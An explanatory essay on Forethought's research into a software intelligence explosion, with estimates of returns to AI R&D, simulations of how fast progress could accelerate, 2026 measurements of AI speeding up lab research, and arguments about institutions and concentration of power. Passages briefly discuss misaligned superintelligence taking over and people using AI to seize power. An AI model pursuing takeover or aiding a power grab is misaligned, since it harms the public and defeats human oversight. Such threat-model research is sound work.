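# Forethought on Software Intelligence Explosions and What Governments Should Do About Them

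## How AI research by AI could accelerate itself

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved software makes those systems better at research, and progress keeps speeding up even without more computer chips. In March 2025 Forethought, a small research nonprofit, published *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that such a period is plausible. They claim that if AI becomes able to do all the work of human AI researchers, the first systems with that ability might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, on existing hardware.

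The possibility of rapid AI progress without more hardware should interest governments because most proposals for governing advanced AI rely on chips, which are slow to make and can be counted. Regulators would track who holds large stocks of hardware, or require safety tests for any model whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Eth and Davidson point out that fast software progress would soon make these measures outdated for the leading developers. A company's AI could go from roughly human research ability to far beyond it without the company buying any hardware that regulators track, and this might happen with systems the company used only internally.

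Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's paper was one of several that Forethought published that spring. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask what else would follow if AI squeezed a century of technological progress into a few years. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about who might use such systems to seize power. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a 2025 simulation to quantify the speed-up itself. The mathematician I. J. Good described the underlying idea in 1965, when he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Eth and Davidson are less certain, and argue that the outcome depends mainly on one number, which researchers can try to estimate.

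### The feedback loop

Developers can improve AI by using more computing power (compute) or by finding better software. Eth and Davidson use "software" to mean everything that improves AI apart from more compute: algorithms, data, training methods, and the tools that developers build around a finished model. ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) is their term for AI that can do every task in AI research and development.

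No developer has announced such a system, but the gap has narrowed quickly since the paper came out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% roughly half a year earlier. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure in a survey of the evidence. Its many authors include Davidson and Eth.

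The loop begins because training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy, so once training ends, the same chips can run a great many copies at once. Eth and Davidson estimated that for a frontier model of early 2025, the number was probably hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second. They expected it to reach many millions within a few years as models grew. Chan and colleagues make a similar estimate with newer figures. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and a model produces around 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a human a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow a factor of ten either way, but even the low estimate of 2 million far exceeds the thousands that frontier companies currently employ.

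A more serious caveat is that the calculation assumes expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as current models do. Eth and Davidson allow that early ASARA might need thousands of seconds of "thinking" to match one second from a human expert, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. They expect this gap to shrink because software progress keeps cutting the cost of running a model of any given ability.

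Going from thousands of researchers to millions would speed up progress, but this alone is a one-off jump. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and that it would double roughly every month or two after ASARA. An explosion requires progress to keep accelerating after that jump. It might, because the new researchers' discoveries could let the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, and the enlarged workforce would then make the next discoveries sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work than the last. Progress would keep accelerating only if the workforce grew faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

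### A toy model

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a deliberately crude model that measures progress only in papers. It starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers, but they never get cleverer. The first doubling takes two papers, and therefore two months. The two cases below differ only in how many papers each later doubling takes.

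| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

In the fizzle, each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, but the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. The fifth is complete after more than two years. In the explosion, each doubling requires only 1.5 times as much work as the last, so with twice the workforce it takes three-quarters as long. The times form a geometric series, 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + …, which sums to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take about seven and a half months, and in theory infinitely many fit into eight.

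Progress can't become infinite, and Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow it eventually if nothing else does first. The model is useful for locating the tipping point. If each doubling requires exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling takes two months, indefinitely. Progress fizzles out if the number of papers required more than doubles each time, and accelerates if it increases by less than that.

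### The returns to software R&D

Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson express the same balance with r, the returns to software R&D. This is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the work done in the field so far, including human work before automation. Software now includes gains in ability as well as efficiency. A gain in ability counts as one doubling if it raises AI's total cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would.

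The speed of the process follows from this definition. If one doubling of effort buys r doublings of software, then one doubling of software requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before it. Meanwhile the workforce has doubled, which halves the time that any given amount of work takes. Each doubling therefore lasts

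2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The toy fizzle, where the work triples, corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and the toy explosion to about 1.7.

With r = 1, the exponent is zero and the pace stays constant. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. If the first takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series takes less than three months. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so if the first takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days.

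Even though progress fizzles in the last sequence, its five doublings improve AI software about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with the yearly improvement of the best AI systems at the time of writing, which also drew on better chips and rising spending. The thirtyfold improvement would also start from systems already able to do all of AI research. If r is below 1, a government that froze the supply of chips on the day ASARA arrived could still face a year of progress at something like the familiar pace.

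Eth and Davidson's formula assumes that each doubling of effort improves software by a fixed number of doublings. They argue from theory that researchers find the easy ideas first and that each idea improves software by some proportion. They also draw analogies to transistors and solar panels, whose costs have fallen for decades by a steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production, and to a standard family of economic growth models with a similar form. They concede that most of this support is speculative or indirect, and they list the formula among the more likely sources of a mistake that would overturn their analysis.

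Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI criticize the model further in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Economists built this kind of model for whole economies, they note, where research inputs grow by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, those inputs would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model also puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that a large enough workforce would finish everything almost at once. Real experiments take time to run, and some discoveries have to wait for others. This objection applies most strongly to the extreme forecasts, and less to whether progress would speed up or slow down over the first few doublings.

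### What the historical record suggests about r

AI systems that could replace human researchers do not exist yet, so Eth and Davidson estimate r from human researchers, reasoning that ASARA would just be a special case in which AI does the work. They calculate r as roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Their crudest example covers algorithms in general. On problems with large datasets, the median algorithm family became about 28% more efficient a year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by something like 7% a year. This gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson tell readers not to rely on that figure.

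For particular fields, Forethought draws on *Estimating Idea Production*, in which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted statistical models to data on research inputs and progress in five areas of software.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
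| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only one of the four ranges is entirely above 1, the one for logic solvers, which are very different from modern AI. Eth and Davidson give computer vision the most weight because it is the field closest to the frontier. A sceptic could reasonably give chess the most weight instead, since its estimate is below 1 and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho say it has the best data of the five. But they call even the chess evidence weak, because they could not rule out that progress attracted research effort instead of resulting from it. They also warn that simply dividing one growth rate by the other probably overstates the returns in chess by a good deal. The figure of 4 for algorithms in general comes from this shortcut.

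Eth and Davidson adjust these estimates upwards for two reasons. First, the estimates mostly measure how efficiently developers can train a system to a given standard. Fine-tuning after the main training run, better tools around the model, and techniques that make it run faster multiply those gains, and Eth and Davidson think they might raise r by up to a factor of two. Second, better training also produces systems that can do new things, which a pure efficiency measure misses. They suggest this adds perhaps another factor of two. Their best guess for r becomes about 1 to 4, before they lower it to account for the fixed stock of chips and without considering the months it takes to train each new model.

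Both factors of two are rough judgements, and without them the evidence suggests a value close enough to 1 to be consistent with either outcome. Still, values of 2 or 3 would not be extraordinary. Davidson's earlier estimates for computer hardware were about 7 over the long run and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. He and Eth think those estimates may be somewhat too high, and they are based on R&D spending, which buys equipment as well as labour.

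### Newer estimates for language models

In 2025 Eth and Davidson had only a preliminary indication from Epoch AI that r was at least as high for language models as for vision. Ho and Whitfill have since published estimates, using the number of research papers as a proxy for effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Language models have the highest estimate and the only 90% interval entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21). Chan and colleagues average the central estimates across the three fields and find that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, very close to the figure in the toy explosion. Their formula differs slightly from Eth and Davidson's because it does not assume that doubling the workforce doubles output.

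Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that paper counts are a poor measure of the research that goes into a frontier model. Their count for language models covers natural language processing, but the residual connection, a standard component of those models, owes a lot to computer vision. So they tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and its spending on compute from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and training efficiency about threefold. With compute weighted at two-thirds of the research input, those figures give an r just under 1. But this measure leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on. If academic effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's inputs, the true r would be higher.

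Estimates of the output side are no more certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho now guesses that software cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability about tenfold a year, while earlier work assumed threefold. He credits Eth and Davidson with noticing that the old figure was too conservative for estimates of r. Ho expects the correction to raise r "several-fold", though a simple ratio of growth rates gives about double. But he also argues that much of the measured progress came from better data and from a handful of inventions that help more as training runs get bigger. In one experiment he cites, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times the compute. Crediting researchers with gains that came from larger training runs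 overstates r. After weighing both corrections, Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before.

Even a reliable estimate of r would apply only after AI research is fully automated. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out what the loop requires while people still do much of the research. They also estimate a return of about 1 for frontier developers, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly triple each year. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of AI ability, takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. With a return of 1, the loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on AI engineers' reports of their own speed, they roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared,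 and is rising. In a research note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the same researchers call the link from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain in the loop.

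## How fast and how far the acceleration could go

Whether r is above or below 1 determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after AI takes over AI research, but not how fast progress is at the start, how sharply the pace then changes, or how long the process can run. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates all three and uses them in a simulation. It concludes that software improvements alone have about a 60% chance of compressing at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing at least ten.

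### The inputs

ASARA could mean one slightly better AI system per researcher or a million far better ones, so Davidson and Houlden fix a definition. Thirty equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher at an AI company, and each thinks 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies research labour by 900. The company's stock of chips stays constant from then on, and nobody pauses to check for safety or legal problems. The outcome then depends on four inputs, and Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

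| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to software R&D (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the median case, 900 times as much labour makes software progress only 8 times as fast, because experiments still need compute and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The evidence for the eightfold figure is mostly opinion. When asked directly, five AI researchers expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5, which Davidson and Houlden convert to a tenfold speed-up in software. The researchers' separate estimates for each source of gain implied 28, and a simple economic formula gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 to be conservative,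 noting that weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements before ASARA arrives.

The distance to the limits of software is even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden start from the human brain, which is thought to use about 10^24 arithmetic operations in a lifetime of learning. They assume training ASARA takes 10^28, so software could improve roughly ten-thousandfold before AI learned as efficiently as a person. They then guess how far human learning falls short of the best possible, given that people take in little data for the size of their brains, spend most of their lives learning things unrelated to their work, and can only share what they know through language. Allowing for uncertainty at both steps, the total room for improvement is 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) has recently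 grown about tenfold a year, so at that rate this amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress. No one has documented gains anywhere near this large. Davidson and Houlden's example is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model to GPT-2's level.

### How r becomes 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and adjust it five times.

| Step | r after the step | Basis |
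|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 | Statistical fit to historical data |
| More efficient training also yields more capable AI | 2.8 | Small experiments suggest a factor of 1.7, studies of human productivity 2.5 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and better tools | 4 | Judgement |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains at each new hardware scale | 1.7 | Two measured doubling times for image recognition, 9 and 16 months |
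| Software is closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 | Extrapolation from the guessed distance to the limits |

The upward steps nearly triple r, but the downward steps leave it slightly below where it started. Small changes to these steps can push the result below 1. Without the adjustment for fine-tuning, prompting and tools, for example, r would end at about 0.8. If ASARA arrives well before 2030, the final subtraction should be smaller because developers will have used up less of the available improvement, and r should be closer to 1.7.

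### The median case

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, counting gains in ability as well as efficiency. An eightfold speed-up cuts this to about 11 days. Each doubling then takes

2^(p(1/r − 1)) = 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)) ≈ 0.97

times as long as the last. The formula from Eth and Davidson's toy model has no p in it, and with the same r it would give 0.89.

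The input p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the number of AI researchers suddenly doubles. In the toy model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so p is 1. Davidson and Houlden estimate p at 0.3, which means doubling the workforce raises the pace by only 23%. They get 0.3 by multiplying 0.6, for the effort lost when people work in parallel, by 0.5, for the share of software progress that comes from labour rather than experiments. If r were 3, each doubling would take 87% as long as the last, compared with 63% if p were 1. A low p also makes a fizzle more gradual. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 9% longer than the last, compared with 35% longer if p were 1.

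The pace also can't keep rising, because Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limits of software. Starting from 1.2, r reaches 1, where progress begins to slow, after a sixth of the distance, or roughly 15 doublings in the median case. By then each doubling takes just under nine days, and the pace is about 30% above its starting level, a small rise next to the eightfold jump that came before it.

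### What the simulation gives

"Three years of progress" means three years of progress at the recent overall rate, from software and compute together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so with compute fixed, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress. To fit that into one year, software must improve at an average of six times its recent pace. Fitting ten years of overall progress into one year requires 20 times the recent pace.

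Three years of progress in one requires software to move at 6 times its recent pace, and ten years in one requires 20 times. The initial speed-up has a log-uniform distribution, so a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. About 60% of draws are above 6, and about 17% are above 20. The full simulation gives similar figures, with a 57% chance of three years of progress in one and an 18% chance of ten. Over a whole year, the feedback loop therefore changes the results little, because runs that accelerate and runs that slow down roughly cancel out. It matters more over short periods. In 12% of runs, ten years of progress happen within four months, which requires software to move at 60 times its recent pace, well beyond any initial speed-up in the range.

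Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated the model behind ChatGPT from OpenAI's o3. A software intelligence explosion would be a leap of that size, starting from AI that already matched top human researchers.

In one variant, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before reaching its full effect. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden think the difference probably comes from the inputs. This variant starts with less advanced software, so they give it a higher r (a median of 1.7) and more room for improvement (a median of 14 years).

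Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. The model doesn't describe how AI would improve software, or allow for a radically new approach or a sudden stall. It could overestimate the acceleration if AI developers have to spend a lot of compute generating data, which they didn't need to do in the past. It could also underestimate the acceleration, because it holds compute constant even though chip production would probably continue. In 2026 Davidson and Houlden published a paper with the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek that covers a wider loop, in which better AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who use that paper's framework, expect this loop to be slower than the one within AI research.

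### Whether researchers can replace experiments

AI researchers may have plenty of ideas, but they need chips to test them. If experiments are the bottleneck, millions of extra researchers will mostly wait for results.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Davidson and Houlden set it at 1. At that value, each doubling of labour raises research input by the same percentage, however scarce compute becomes relative to labour. Below 1, a fixed stock of compute caps research input. Suppose labour and compute matter equally at first, and ASARA then multiplies labour by 900. With an elasticity of 1, research input rises 30-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

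According to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, if the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find as software advances. But if improvements did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion again depends on whether the returns to research are high enough.

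Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure the elasticity produced two opposite answers. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. From how much OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek increased their compute per employee in response, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. But frontier models grew over the same period, so each experiment close to frontier scale needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

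The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. They warn that if the true ratio changed over time, the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of staff and compute to their teams, or at least ask managers how much faster they would work with twice as much of each.

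Eth and Davidson expect ASARA to find ways around the shortage:

- More efficient software makes an experiment of any given size cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- Researchers can run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.
- Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments better, and stop each one as soon as it has given its answer.
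- Work could shift towards fine-tuning, prompting and tools, which take much less compute.

They still lower their estimate of r from about 1 to 4 to about 0.5 to 2.

Efficiency gains help less if progress depends on experiments at frontier scale. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms raise the effective compute of experiments and frontier models alike, so the number of frontier-scale experiments stays the same. Extrapolating from smaller experiments would help only if ASARA is better at it than people are. But Davidson and Houlden argue that growing compute never increased the number of frontier-scale experiments either, and software still improved quickly. That is some evidence against a hard ceiling, but staff at frontier developers grew only two- or threefold a year over that period, so we can't infer from it what a 900-fold increase would do. If the elasticity is below 1,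 a single discount to r would also be too generous, because r would keep falling as the number of researchers grew.

Fixed hardware could also limit progress if some algorithms only help in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once developers stopped adding compute. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less pessimistic explanation, that developers expected ever more compute and so had little reason to look for algorithms that work best on a fixed amount. Davidson and Houlden's cut in r from 3 to 1.7 is meant to account for this problem, but it relies on figures from image recognition between 2012 and the early 2020s.

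### The time it takes to train new models

Training a frontier model can take months. If each generation of AI needs a training run that long before it can help build the next, software can't keep doubling every few days for long.

Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, a company might train models three times as fast and still have a tenfold gain left to make them better. Some improvements, such as better tools, need no new training run. They therefore expect retraining to delay an explosion more than prevent it, though they accept that r might not stay above 1 if developers have to keep shortening their runs.

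Davidson and Houlden test this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. In an accelerating run, they normally expect the pace to double after about five doublings of software. Here it takes six, because one doubling is used to shorten training. The estimated chances hardly change, at 57% for three years of progress in one year and 19% for ten. This offers limited reassurance, because the adjustment also reduces the slowdown in runs where progress decelerates, and because results over a single year depend mainly on the initial speed-up.

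### Other forecasts

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes a faster explosion. It relies less on the returns to research and more on how long humans would need to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind that scenario. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion would be unlikely to improve algorithms more than tenfold, while Davidson and Houlden expect an improvement of at least several factors of ten. Much of the disagreement is about whether compute limits research.

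In August 2025 METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. These figures aren't directly comparable with Davidson and Houlden's 60%, because theirs applies only once ASARA exists.

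### How much AI had sped up research by late 2026

Developers now publish figures on AI's role in their own research, but most of these measure how much work AI does rather than how much progress results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that AI did 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate how far AI had automated each kind of work. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. The 26% figure is therefore a model's rating of its own role, and it doesn't measure whether the research succeeded or how much it improved the next model.

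OpenAI's figures need the same care. In September 2026, its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agent time for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures how long agents run, not what they discover. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also cautions that overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in code and experiments. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November, agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

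Even a reliable measure of productivity would be hard to translate into progress. Anthropic's staff estimated in spring 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, or a factor of 40. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough. The gap largely reflects the same disagreement about compute, since faster researchers help much less if they have to wait for experiments.

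The best direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined results for released and unreleased models, data on compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic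 said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that this puts events several months ahead of *AI 2027*, and that on a naive extrapolation AI will be able to fully take over its own improvement in less than a year. Outsiders can't check much of the basis for METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

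If METR is right, progress has already sped up by an amount that Davidson and Houlden put at the low end of what would follow full automation. If software accounted for half of progress before, doubling overall progress without faster growth in compute means that software is improving about three times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's range for ASARA starts at a twofold speed-up, so its lowest values look too cautious, although METR's baseline is more recent than theirs and its evidence comes mainly from tasks with clear answers. Today's systems would also already be using up the easier improvements, which they warn would leave ASARA with lower returns and less room to improve.

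## Why fast AI progress could overwhelm institutions and concentrate power

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that the acceleration in AI described so far would spread to the rest of science and engineering once AI can do the work of human researchers in general. They expect the world would then make as much technological progress in less than ten years as it made in the last hundred. They think AI will probably be able to do this work within two decades, and is fairly likely to be able to within one.

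### A century of technology in a decade

The argument compares the growth of human research effort, about 4% a year, with that of AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. The stock of chips available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5, for example, cost $20 per million tokens when OpenAI released it in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. Together, these two trends mean companies could run 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year, which is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

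Even growth this fast is hard to notice while AI contributes very little to research. But at 25-fold a year, AI research effort would go from 1% of human effort to matching it in less than 18 months, and a year later it would be 25 times human effort.

Making technology advance ten times as fast takes far more than ten times the effort, because research in general has the same kinds of diminishing returns as AI research. Using a standard growth model that accounts for these, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year.

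This is so far below 25-fold a year that the argument doesn't depend on a software intelligence explosion. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research never becomes self-sustaining, and training runs stop growing once AI matches human researchers. Each year, the chips for running AI only double and algorithms improve 2.5-fold, so AI research effort grows fivefold. Over a decade, that is growth of about ten-million-fold, enough for more than 300 years of progress in the paper's model.

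The conservative scenario assumes that software improves about 10,000-fold, which is reasonable. In Eth and Davidson's simple model, with r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, progress slows, but software still improves about 6,000-fold in ten years. The scenario's thousandfold growth in chips is harder to reconcile with the power shortage that is supposed to stop training runs from growing. But the software gains alone would exceed the required factor of 600.

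### Institutions at human speed

To show what this would mean for governments, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The moon landing comes in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the administration would probably have taken a quite different and riskier course.

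Faster technological progress would be difficult to handle because people would still need as long as they do now to think, learn and persuade one another, and many political institutions run on fixed schedules. If these sped up equally, history would follow the same path, only faster. To illustrate the mismatch, the paper offers a second version in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

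In that version, the missile crisis would still take thirteen days of ordinary deliberation, during which technology would advance by about four months. A president could probably cope with that. Slower processes would fare much worse. Technology would advance by 40 years during a four-year term of office, and by 50 years during a treaty negotiation that took five. Governments also take decades to learn from their mistakes, and by then the technology that caused those mistakes would be long out of date.

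### Grand challenges, and which of them can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how we handle it would significantly affect the value of present and future life. One example is new weapons, such as cheap engineered pathogens or drone swarms, which could kill enormous numbers of people. A country about to lose its military lead might also be tempted to attack first. A second example is the status of AI systems that might be conscious. Giving each copy of an AI a vote would hand political power to whichever AI copied itself fastest, but giving them no protection could allow suffering on a huge scale. A third is space, where the first country or company to build an industry could turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance without attacking anyone.

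A sceptic might say that most of this can wait for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If it is misaligned, pursuing goals its developers did not intend, it will take over and the other challenges won't matter. If it is aligned, it can solve them better than people can. The paper accepts this for some problems. Searching by hand for new drugs today achieves little if AI will soon search much faster, and nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough for AI to help governments prepare. But waiting would not work in several other situations:

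- A problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it. People could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country, and they would then control the superintelligence that came later.
- Some decisions are hard to reopen. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and in 2025 the paper expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
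- Preparation can take years. Replacing leaders takes time, and so does learning enough to judge an AI's advice.
- Rivals can strike a bargain only while they don't know who will win. The US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

The case for acting early is strongest for preventing power grabs and sharing power, because whoever controls later AI would not want to use it against their own advantage. The case is weaker for treaties in general, since AI might also help countries find and negotiate agreements.

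When Moorhouse discussed *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, one reader objected that nobody has shown that superintelligence can be aligned. The reader put the chance of an AI takeover at about 90% and wanted a global moratorium. Moorhouse agreed that anyone with such a high estimate should concentrate on preventing takeover, but argued that the other work keeps some of its value. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% should value preventing it 60 times as highly as someone who puts it at 1%, but should value work on the other challenges only about 0.4 times as highly, because those challenges matter in 40% of futures instead of 99%. At the reader's 90%, that figure falls to about 0.1.

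### Experiments, adoption and regulation

A more direct objection is that research requires more than thinking. Drug trials must wait for human bodies to respond, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could sustain it even if medicine made no progress. Like Eth and Davidson, they also expect abundant AI labour to get more out of each experiment. To be cautious, they raise the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold. In the conservative scenario, research effort grows by a thousand times that amount, though software gains alone would only just be enough if the number of chips stopped growing.

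This allowance is adequate only if experiments slow progress by a fixed factor rather than capping it. Whitfill and Wu could not determine which is true even for AI research, and experiments in many other sciences are slower. The argument also relies on average progress across fields, but a century of progress in mathematics and software would not by itself produce drone armies or industry in space. The more the average depends on those fields, the fewer grand challenges come with it.

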